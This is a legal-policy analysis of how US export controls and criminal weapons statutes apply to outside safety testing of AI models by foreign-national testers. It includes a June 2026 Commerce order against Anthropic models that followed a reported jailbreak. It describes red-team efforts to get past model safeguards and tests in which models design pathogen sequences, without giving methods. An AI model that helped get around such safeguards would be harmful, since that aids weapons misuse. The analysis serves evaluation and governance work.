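The rule's 2019 wording, preserved in LegalFix's *Section 744.6*, was narrower. It covered work that a US person knew "will directly assist" in making or using biological weapons. BIS replaced it in January 2021 through *Expansion of Certain End Use and End User Controls* (2021), which carried out a 2018 statute directing the President to control US persons' activities connected with such weapons. Under the old text, a tester could have argued that scoring a model's replies does not directly assist anyone. That argument is less certain under the current text, which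 uses the words "may" and "benefit".

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a genuine evaluation should still fall outside the rule, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon and the tester's purpose is to prevent misuse. The rule's structure supports them, since it prohibits helping with an end use, meaning somebody's actual work on a weapon, and a good-faith test involves no such work. A tester also violates the rule only if it knows that its service may help such work. If the nonprofit keeps its transcripts secure, it is hard to identify a weapons project that its staff knew they might be helping.

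The argument is weaker for some kinds of test than for others. Asking a model short factual questions about pathogens looks nothing like designing a weapon, but Bloomfield and colleagues also describe evaluations in which a model has to design pathogen sequences and draft matching laboratory protocols. If the model succeeds, the output is arguably a weapon design, even though nobody intends to build it, and a prosecutor who wanted to stretch the rule would start with these tests. Developers can reduce the risk by testing the model on a harmless stand-in organism, as Anthropic does in some of its tests, but they then have to infer how it would perform on a dangerous one.

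No license exception applies to support for chemical or biological weapons, so a tester who falls within the rule needs an individual license. Using public sources is a doubtful defense, because the section expressly excludes published information from its rules on advanced computer chips but has no matching exclusion for weapons. BIS does not require a license under this rule for an activity that already requires one from the State Department.

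Neither agency appears to have settled the question publicly. Bloomfield and colleagues called for explicit guidance in December 2025, but § 744.6 still had no exclusion for AI evaluations as of August 13, 2026, and neither did BIS's definitions of exports and releases as of August 17. Guidance could also exist outside the regulations, so a developer planning a test should ask BIS and DDTC directly. BIS can give advisory opinions on request. A cautious developer would ask whether its evaluation counts as support at all before applying for a license, since an application might look like a concession that it does.

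### What a developer can arrange now

Companies that handle controlled information usually write a technology control plan, a set of internal procedures for keeping the information from people who lack permission to see it. Just Security recommends a plan for AI developers that combines full logs of model use, personnel screening, digital and physical security, staff training and regular audits. Universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already work this way. A plan does not authorize any exports, so if the South African sees the Nipah reply despite it, the developer has still made an unlicensed export.

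For the example test, the plan could sort questions by subject before anyone logs in. All five testers could work on subjects that aren't on any control list. Questions about most listed pathogens could go to everyone except the South African. Questions about the two excepted toxins and about military uses would go only to the US citizen and the Brazilian. The South African could move to the cyber half of the test once a lawyer had checked the separate entries for computer code.

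Sorting works well for a fixed list of short questions but badly for long conversations in which a specialist follows up on the model's replies, and those conversations may be the most informative part of the test. Software cannot reliably catch replies that fall into another category because, as Just Security notes, automated systems cannot yet make export classifications with the necessary judgment. A US person would have to read the replies before foreign colleagues saw them. That slows the work, and the reader may lack the expertise to recognize a controlled reply.

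A simpler choice is to use only US persons. This needs no license and testing can start at once, but it removes three of the nonprofit's five testers. The loss is greatest in fields where much of the expertise is foreign. For example, researchers in the United States, Switzerland and the UK wrote a paper in *Science*, cited by Bloomfield and colleagues, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped to fix them. Developers sometimes limit a team to US citizens, which is stricter than the law requires and would exclude the Brazilian, whom both sets of rules treat the same as the American.

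If the Briton flies to San Francisco to work at the developer's offices, an ordinary export to the UK becomes a deemed export to the UK, and the licensing answer stays the same for both replies. The Briton also becomes a US person under § 744.6 for the length of the visit. Working on site does give the developer control over copies, because nobody can forward a transcript from a locked room and the developer can see who is looking at which screen.

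On-site testing takes more time and makes testers less independent, because they have to travel and then work while watched by the company they are assessing. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". They are discussing deep access to a model's internals, though, and a biology test that needs only a screen and a keyboard is easier to host.

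Keeping all transcripts in one log under one custodian makes it possible to show later who read what. This matters because, under the EAR, information is released to a person inside the United States when an inspection or exchange reveals it to her. If a controlled transcript sat in a shared folder and the South African never opened it, the log would be the best evidence that no release took place. Whether the Briton opens the file matters less, because sending it to London is already an export unless the sender has encrypted it properly.

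Keeping a central log can conflict with the tester's privacy, but encryption can partly resolve this. Under the EAR, storing or sending unclassified technology is not an export if the data has end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards or is equally effective, and if nobody intentionally stores it in an arms-embargoed country. The nonprofit could therefore encrypt its transcripts, leave them on the developer's servers and give only the US citizen the key. The developer could not read the transcripts, but the nonprofit could decrypt them if BIS asked. Giving the South African the key would need the same permission as giving her the transcripts if the person who gave it to her knew an unauthorized release would follow.

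Testers can also leave controlled detail out of their reports. The US citizen and the Brazilian might read the raw replies and give their colleagues only scores and general findings, for example that the model gave correct advice on eight of ten steps. This fits the security principles of Hurel and colleagues, who recommend sharing data only with those who need it and for a limited time. Leaving out the detail takes little time or money and lets the whole team discuss the results.

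The drawback is that nobody else can check the scoring. If the South African is the best judge of whether a step would work, a less expert scorer may get it wrong, and she cannot correct the score. The developer faces a similar problem when it fixes its safeguards, because the engineers who retrain a filter usually want to see the replies it should have blocked, and some of those engineers are also foreign persons.

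Most developers would do best to combine these measures. For the nonprofit's test, that would mean getting a multiyear license for the South African if she is a regular member of the team, sorting everyone's questions by subject, and limiting military questions and the two toxins to a group of US persons. The Canadian and the Briton could still do most of the biology work. But the developer would have to know each tester's nationality and help decide who asks what, so outsiders may reasonably question the test's independence.

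### Export liability as a reason to test

Export law can encourage testing as well as obstruct it. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a developer worried about liability for a released model's answers has a reason to find out what the model can write before millions of people can use it. Removing the liability entirely would weaken that reason, so they want the agencies to make evaluation easier while keeping developers interested in the results.

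Developers have a stronger incentive to test their models if they expect the rules to be enforced. Without a known penalty for a model's output, a company may see the risk from releasing an untested model as remote. Testing also creates legal risk, because a company that has tested its model will find it harder to claim ignorance afterward.

The incentive also does little to help outside testers. A developer worried about exports can learn much of what it needs from its own US employees, without involving foreign persons or waiting for a license. Export liability may therefore increase testing overall while reducing the amount the nonprofit does.

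## When access to the model is itself treated as an export

Sorting testers' questions by subject works only if the law restricts particular answers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead restricted two whole models. Its order required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, whatever they asked it. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, but no court appears to have ruled on the legal theory behind it. A developer planning a test with foreign staff therefore has to consider whether logging in could require a license, as well as whether particular answers could.

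### Weights, outputs and use

Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on the dangerous content it can produce, and on any access to the running model. Weights fit export law most easily because they are a file that one person can send to another. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. But a tester with remote access never receives the weights, so a control on them mostly affects the developer's foreign employees.

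In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an export control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. BIS deleted its list entry, 4E091, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

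Without that entry, weights are probably still technology under the EAR, but no list entry names them. The developer in the example test could normally send a copy of the model to London without a license, unless it knew of a weapons use or had received an order like the one in June.

### What BIS told cloud companies

Before June 2026, BIS had repeatedly told companies that using a computer or program remotely is not an export of it. Its first advisory opinion on the subject (BIS, 2009) concerned companies that rent out computing capacity over the internet. BIS concluded that the service falls outside the EAR because the provider does not send the user any "commodity, software, or technology", so the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

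Under the limits BIS attached, sending software or instructions that are not public can still be an export, and the rule against supporting weapons work still applies. A provider therefore needs a license if it knows its service will help someone build a biological weapon.

The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's servers, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the situation closest to the use of a hosted AI model, in which customers run a vendor's program on the vendor's servers without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government and the program contained restricted encryption. By the same reasoning, AISI could use a developer's model from London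 without receiving an export of the model.

However, BIS added in the same opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context", so controls could still apply to a model's outputs. A developer could cite the opinion to defend letting the Briton log in, but not to defend the release of an unpublished weapons protocol if the model then produced one.

The 2009 opinion also bears on who exports a model's reply. BIS reasoned that when a foreign customer exports data resulting from its use of the provider's computers, the customer gets the primary benefit, so the provider is not the exporter. An AI developer might make the same argument, but it fits a commissioned test badly. The cloud customer in the 2009 opinion brought its own data, and the provider could not see which application it was running, whereas an AI developer supplies the program that writes the reply and wants the test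 results for itself.

Companies across the industry have relied on these three BIS opinions, all of which were still on the agency's website on June 30, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But BIS bases each opinion on the facts it received, and it warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The opinions also cover only the EAR, so a developer worried about the ITAR could not rely on them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) found that no other major export agency had issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

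### A bill to control remote access

A bill in the US Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote use. It covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Read literally, the definition applies even when the user and the item are both in the United States, so the South African in San Francisco would be using a model remotely if its servers were in Virginia.

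The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's page on the bill. The bill was still in the Senate's banking committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's page.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write an agency's existing power into law to settle a dispute about it. A vote in one chamber also does not change the law.

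### The June 2026 order

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards, went to selected organizations.

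Soon afterward, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way past the guardrails. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The two sides describe the finding differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein quotes, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic says that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the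 order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Rasser wrote later that month that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated the claims.

Anthropic received the order as an is-informed letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. They take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to specific parties in China. This one, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

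The letter left US persons free to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce then eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to permit access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex. The permission also covers the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the terms quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not permit the same access to Fable 5. On June 30 Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 was back in public use by July 1, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

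The government did not give up the legal claim. Kessler told the committee that is-informed letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. He also warned that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer stayed out of the voluntary pre-release review that the president set up by executive order in June.

### The powers that Commerce cited

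Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The military-intelligence section of the EAR allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The military-intelligence section is a poor match for what Commerce did, because it covers a short list of countries and does not obviously justify a license requirement for a Canadian. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

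Both powers let Commerce require a license for exporting an item, so Commerce still has to show that the model is a controlled item and that using it counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown describes both claims as novel. The definition of technology also requires some other item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use, and the letter did not identify one.

### Is using a model a "release"?

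To treat access inside the United States as an export, Commerce has to show that the developer releases the model to a foreign person when she uses it. BIS's own explanation of "release" is the strongest evidence against this. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A user who types a prompt sees the model's answer but not its weights, architecture or source code. For a user abroad, Commerce could instead argue that the developer has sent the model out of the country, but the model stays on American servers.

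Commerce's best reply is that using a model amounts to gradually releasing it if enough use can reproduce much of what the model does. In distillation, someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories have extracted abilities from its models this way.

Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy with ordinary software, that the chance of distillation should not make a chat session a deemed export. A skilled programmer can sometimes laboriously work backward from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The analogy is persuasive, though it covers only deemed exports.

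Distillation is an even weaker argument against a safety test. It requires a large number of model outputs, and the five testers have three weeks, named accounts and a contract. A developer could make the risk negligible by capping the number of prompts. The argument that access counts as a release of technology becomes stronger as access gets deeper. A tester with white-box access can inspect the weights, which probably reveals the technology.

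Commerce might also cite the Treasury Department's economic sanctions, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia. According to Harvard Law Review, this probably would not help, because sanctions rest on a different statute with different wording. Treating each of the model's answers as controlled technology would avoid the dispute over "release", because the user plainly receives the answer, but the June letter did not use that approach.

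According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked the EAR's exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was widely available. That defense would not be available for a test in which a developer gives a model without safeguards to a few selected people, because the developer could hardly call that model published.

The text of the rules and BIS's past statements clearly favor the argument that ordinary remote use is not a release. But that argument gives a developer only limited protection. Civil penalties do not require fault, and a company that has received an is-informed letter can no longer say it did not know a license was necessary. Ignoring the letter would also be evidence of willfulness if the company lost in court. Anthropic objected publicly to the order but complied within hours, and other developers would probably do the same.

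### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and US company that builds litigation software, sued the government in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which Legion described as integral to its platform. Mayer Brown says the company has employees in Canada. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

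Legion mainly argues that no statute gave Commerce this power. It invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this the most consequential part of the case because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. A ruling on this ground would apply equally to a future order against another developer.

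The case may never produce a ruling on whether remote use is an export. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and courts generally dismiss a case as moot once no live dispute remains. Legion could answer that the government might do the same thing again, and Kessler's testimony would support that argument. The court does not appear to have ruled, so developers still lack a judicial answer.

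### What such a letter would do to the example test

Suppose BIS sends the California developer a letter like the one Anthropic received, naming the model that the nonprofit is testing. The table shows who could still log in. This assumes the named model includes the unmitigated version, which seems likely because Commerce was worried about users getting past the safeguards.

| Tester | Under a letter like that of June 12 | After relief like that of June 26, if the nonprofit is an approved partner |
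|---|---|---|
| US citizen, San Francisco | No license | No license |
| Brazilian with US permanent residence, San Francisco | No license | No license |
| Canadian on a visa, San Francisco | License | No license if employed by the nonprofit |
| South African on a visa, San Francisco | License | No license if employed by the nonprofit |
| Briton, London | License | No license if employed by the nonprofit |

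The June 26 relief would help the nonprofit's staff only if the nonprofit were an approved partner. Anthropic described the approved organizations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States, and a small testing group does not obviously fit that description. AISI, as a foreign government body, would not have been covered either.

The letter is much cruder than the controls on outputs, which would let the Canadian and the Briton read the Nipah reply and let the South African work on any uncontrolled subject. Under the letter, all three lose access to the whole model regardless of country or subject, so a plan that sorts questions by topic does not help.

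The developer would at least not have to end the whole test. Anthropic switched its models off for everyone because it had hundreds of millions of users to screen, but a developer that knows its five testers by name can close three accounts and leave two open.

The remaining two could try to keep their colleagues involved by having the US citizen type the Canadian's questions and show her the answers. This looks permissible if the replies are uncontrolled, because the letter controls the model and not its replies. But the EAR also restricts acts that cause a release to someone else, and BIS might see the arrangement as a way around its order. A cautious lawyer would ask BIS first, which would take up much of a three-week test.

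A letter could also arrive halfway through the test, and a license would probably come too late to help. Anthropic's letter arrived without warning on a Friday evening. Because these letters are private, the nonprofit might learn of one only when its accounts stopped working. The contract could require the developer to tell the testers about any new restriction and to extend the schedule.

The same letter would also interfere with repairs. Rozenshtein warns that restricting a developer's foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers it needs to fix the problem. At Anthropic, that restriction lasted two weeks for Mythos 5 and longer for Fable 5.

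The June episode may make developers warier of letting testers share what they find. A jailbreak report passed to a cabinet member ended with two products offline worldwide. This gives a developer reason to insist that testers report only to it, at least until it has had time to respond. Such a change would reduce what governments learn from outside tests, though no one has documented it in testing contracts.

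### Britain's access to American models

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. This claim comes from a single unnamed source, but later events are consistent with it. The partners approved on June 26 were all American, and foreign access in general returned only when Commerce lifted the restrictions altogether.

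Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had not given AISI the model to test before launch, although it had given access to comparable US organizations. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the claim that this was the first time anyone had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. In a statement to ITPro, the Cabinet Office did not dispute the report and said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

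Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision when these articles appeared. UK officials reportedly fear that American AI companies are becoming more protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. A policy analyst at the Tony Blair Institute expects more exclusions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain's regulation of online speech was the reason. These are outsiders' interpretations, and none comes with evidence of Anthropic's reasons.

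An export order is possible but looks unlikely. Commerce had lifted the June restrictions two months earlier, and no one has reported a new letter. At about the same time, OpenAI gave AISI its GPT-6 Astra model to test before public release, so there was no general ban on British testing. Anthropic also let the EU's cybersecurity agency begin testing the older Mythos 5 that week. A private letter covering only Mythos 5.1 would fit these facts, but so would a commercial decision, a tight schedule or a wish to avoid another fight with Washington.

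The decision's effect on testing is easier to judge than its cause. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its US counterpart. Rasser puts CAISI's funding at roughly a tenth of AISI's. When a developer leaves AISI out, CAISI may not have the resources to make up for the lost testing.

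### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on "Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology". BIS describes this technology as chips and servers, although the title suggests that the rule covers AI models. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), also describes a rule about semiconductors and computing power in data centers.

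The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a license to export advanced AI chips, or related software and technology, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The license requirement also applies if a customer's ultimate parent company is based there. The threshold counts the combined processing power of linked data centers, so operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work across connected sites.

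This rule requires a license when someone ships the chips or changes how they are used, and the remote customer matters only as the reason for the requirement. BIS therefore did not need to call remote use an export, which is consistent with the cloud opinions. BIS could not easily write a similar rule for a model that never leaves its developer's servers, because there is no shipment to license.

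The November rule changes almost nothing for the example test, because the five testers may use the developer's model on its American servers without coming under the rule. The rule also removes the unenforced entry for weights, which leaves the Commerce list with no entry written for AI models. Commerce could add one, and Mayer Brown mentions a holding category, 0Y521, that BIS could use once it has worked out which technical features concern it. Developers would then know which models BIS considers sensitive, but the entry would not settle whether a foreign tester who logs in has received an export.

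## Criminal laws on weapons information

An export license determines who may read a controlled answer, but producing or sharing that answer may still be a crime. Criminal laws on weapons information do not exempt US citizens. They apply to all five testers in the example and to the developer as a company. Most US offenses depend on what the accused knew or intended, which protects people who test a model to prevent misuse. That protection is weaker for nuclear information and under British law.

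### What US prosecutors would have to prove

The table covers the main federal offenses apart from the nuclear ones. All are in title 18 of the U.S. Code.

| Offense | Conduct | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 842(p)(2)(A) | Teaching or distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intends the information to serve a federal crime of violence | 20 years |
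| § 842(p)(2)(B) | The same, to a particular person | Knows that this person intends to use it for such a crime | 20 years |
| § 175(a) | Developing, making or holding a biological agent, toxin or delivery system, or helping a state or organization to do so | Acts knowingly, and the agent is for use as a weapon | Life |
| § 229 | Developing, making, holding or using a chemical weapon, or helping anyone to do so | Acts knowingly | Any number of years; life or the death penalty if someone dies |
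| § 2339A | Giving material support, including training and expert advice | Knows or intends that it will serve one of a list of terrorism-related crimes | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| § 2 | Aiding or abetting any federal crime | Intends to help the crime succeed | Same as for the crime itself |

Section 842(p) comes closest to describing a biology test. Congress passed it after bomb recipes spread online following the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the statute's weapons of mass destruction include biological and chemical weapons, that "any person" includes companies, and that sending information over the internet seems clearly to be covered. "Any person" normally excludes governments, so CAISI could not be a defendant, although its staff could. A developer whose server sends a tester weapons instructions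 has therefore arguably met every element of the offense except the guilty state of mind.

A good-faith developer or tester does not have that state of mind. In 1995 the Senate approved a broader text, which covered anyone who "intends or knows" that the information will be used for a federal crime. A company with hundreds of millions of users might know that in a statistical sense. Under the version that became law, knowledge is enough only if the defendant knows what a particular recipient intends. The developer in the example knows its five recipients by name, and as far as it knows, they intend to write a report.

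Good motives do not protect someone who does know of a plan. In *United States v. Arthur*, decided in December 2025, the court upheld the knowledge offense against a First Amendment challenge. According to a summary by the legal database Casemine, the offense does not require the teacher to share the student's aim. If the nonprofit's director learned that a colleague was planning an attack and kept sending him transcripts, her wish to finish the evaluation would not be a defense.

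Prosecutors also use the section against people who publish to the general public. The Justice Department's *Sweet Springs, Missouri Man Indicted for Engaging in Business of Manufacturing Explosives* describes charges from May 2026 against Jordan Derrick, who posted instructional videos. The department alleges that the man who attacked New Orleans on January 1, 2025, downloaded some of them. Derrick is presumed innocent. A blogger quoted by Military Times (2026) predicts that prosecutors will struggle to prove intent because the videos never called for violence. A private test would be harder to prosecute because the material goes only to people hired to assess it.

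Section 175 concerns biological weapons themselves. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* limits the main offense to an agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". Text is none of these, and even a complete genetic sequence is only a design until someone makes it. A prosecutor might call the design an attempt to develop a weapon, but would have to show that someone intended to go beyond the design. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* adds that the section exempts protective work and bona fide research. Congress also specified that nothing in the act creating the section should restrict "peaceful scientific research or development".

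Researchers worry about the word "assists", which appears in both weapons statutes. Under section 175, the help must go to a foreign state or an organization, and the helper must know about the weapons work. Section 229 more broadly covers knowingly assisting anyone "in any way" to make or hold a chemical weapon. But its definition of a chemical weapon excludes chemicals intended for peaceful research or protection, and scoring a model's answers does not help anybody build one. The Supreme Court also read the section narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014), when it refused to apply it to a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's mailbox and door handle.

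Other offenses can apply if the testers go into a laboratory to check whether a protocol works. Section 175(b) makes it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. Section 175b separately makes it a crime to knowingly possess certain dangerous agents without the required federal registration, even for a peaceful purpose. The nonprofit would therefore need a registered laboratory to work with those agents.

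Material support can consist entirely of words, so a model's answer could qualify as expert advice. A good-faith tester would still lack the required knowledge or intent. A related offense, section 2339B, is stricter about support for designated foreign terrorist organizations. Anyone who supports such a group, knowing that it has been designated or that it engages in terrorism, is guilty even if the support was meant for a peaceful purpose. Checking testers and their employers against the government's lists should address that risk.

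### Is removing the safeguards a form of aiding and abetting?

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, gives developers some reason to worry. It lists "intentionally configuring models to bypass safety filters" as one kind of conduct that could show a criminal purpose, and the developer in the example has done something very close to that.

Configuration alone is not enough, however. Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a helper must take a step that furthers the crime and intend to facilitate it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack sued social media companies for aiding and abetting. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the law requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing. *Taamneh* was a civil case, but the Court drew on criminal law, and the Reporters Committee's *The Twitter decision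 is about more than the internet* describes civil and criminal aiding and abetting as similar, though they may differ somewhat.

*Taamneh* protects the operator of a public chatbot better than it protects a developer in a commissioned test. The Court emphasized that the platforms served hundreds of millions of people and treated ISIS like any other user. It also noted a long-standing reluctance to impose aiding-and-abetting liability for "mere passive nonfeasance" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog). A developer that prepares a special version for five people acts deliberately and treats them differently from its other users. It has to argue that it had no criminal purpose and, usually, that there was no crime to assist.

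Two earlier prosecutions suggest how courts look for purpose. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Prosecutors won convictions against three of its officers at trial. FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. Just Security identifies three differences between the cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. The first seems to count against the developer of an unmitigated model, since the model's help is very specific. The other two seem to favor the developer, because the help benefits testers and the developer wants better safeguards.

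A dishonest tester is a more serious problem. Suppose the US citizen on the team secretly plans to use the model's answers in an attack. The developer is not an accomplice unless it knew of the plan and meant to help. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing willful blindness, meaning that the developer deliberately avoided the facts. If a colleague reported the man's threats and the developer chose not to ask questions, its promise not to read transcripts would look like an excuse. It is different if the developer made the promise only to protect the test's independence, before anyone was under suspicion. The colleague's report need not have reached senior management, because a company can be criminally liable for what an employee does within the job and partly for the company's benefit.

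In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, although he added that the law is technology neutral. The speech does not bind later prosecutors or the states.

Florida has taken a more aggressive view. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University. The inquiry relies on a state law that treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier said in September he would seek new criminal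 penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, which may mean he doubts that existing law is enough. The investigation concerns a public product and a user who killed people, so even a conviction would not make a harmless evaluation criminal.

### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

A developer can rely least on its good intentions when the subject is nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data. According to the encyclopedia entry *Restricted Data*, it includes "all data" on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and using that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government declassifies or removes it.

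Most government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes Restricted Data as "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever wrote it. On this reading, if a model works out an undisclosed detail of a bomb design from open textbooks, its answer is classified as soon as it appears. The Energy Department itself has called the doctrine controversial, according to the encyclopedia entry *Born secret*.

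The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. A lesser communication offense, with a maximum of ten years in prison, requires only "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways. Receiving the data is a crime only if the recipient has the intent required for the more serious offense. A tester who reads an answer in good faith therefore faces little risk under these provisions, but a developer that sends the data or a tester who forwards it faces more.

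The reference to a foreign nation's advantage complicates international testing. If a model without safeguards gave AISI in London an answer about weapons design, a prosecutor could argue that a foreign government had gained an advantage, even though Britain is an ally. Britain and the United States share some nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement, but a private developer cannot use that agreement on its own authority.

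Only one well-known case has tested how far the doctrine applies to private writing. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government objected to "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on it.

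A language model that combines public facts does much the same thing as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson argue that a developer would probably be liable for such an answer. They note that Warren seemed to treat "reason to believe" as given once the information looked harmful, and that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their own models. Their argument overstates what the case can support, because Warren was deciding whether to block an article temporarily, which does not require proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment lets the government punish people for combining public facts, or how much those people must have known.

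Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's weights could themselves be born secret if anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, but that only the outputs would count if the developer can stop the model from revealing the information. Removing the filters from a test version makes it harder to argue that only the outputs count. Under this theory, which no court has accepted, a developer that hands over a copy of the unfiltered weights could be handing over Restricted Data even before anyone prompts the model.

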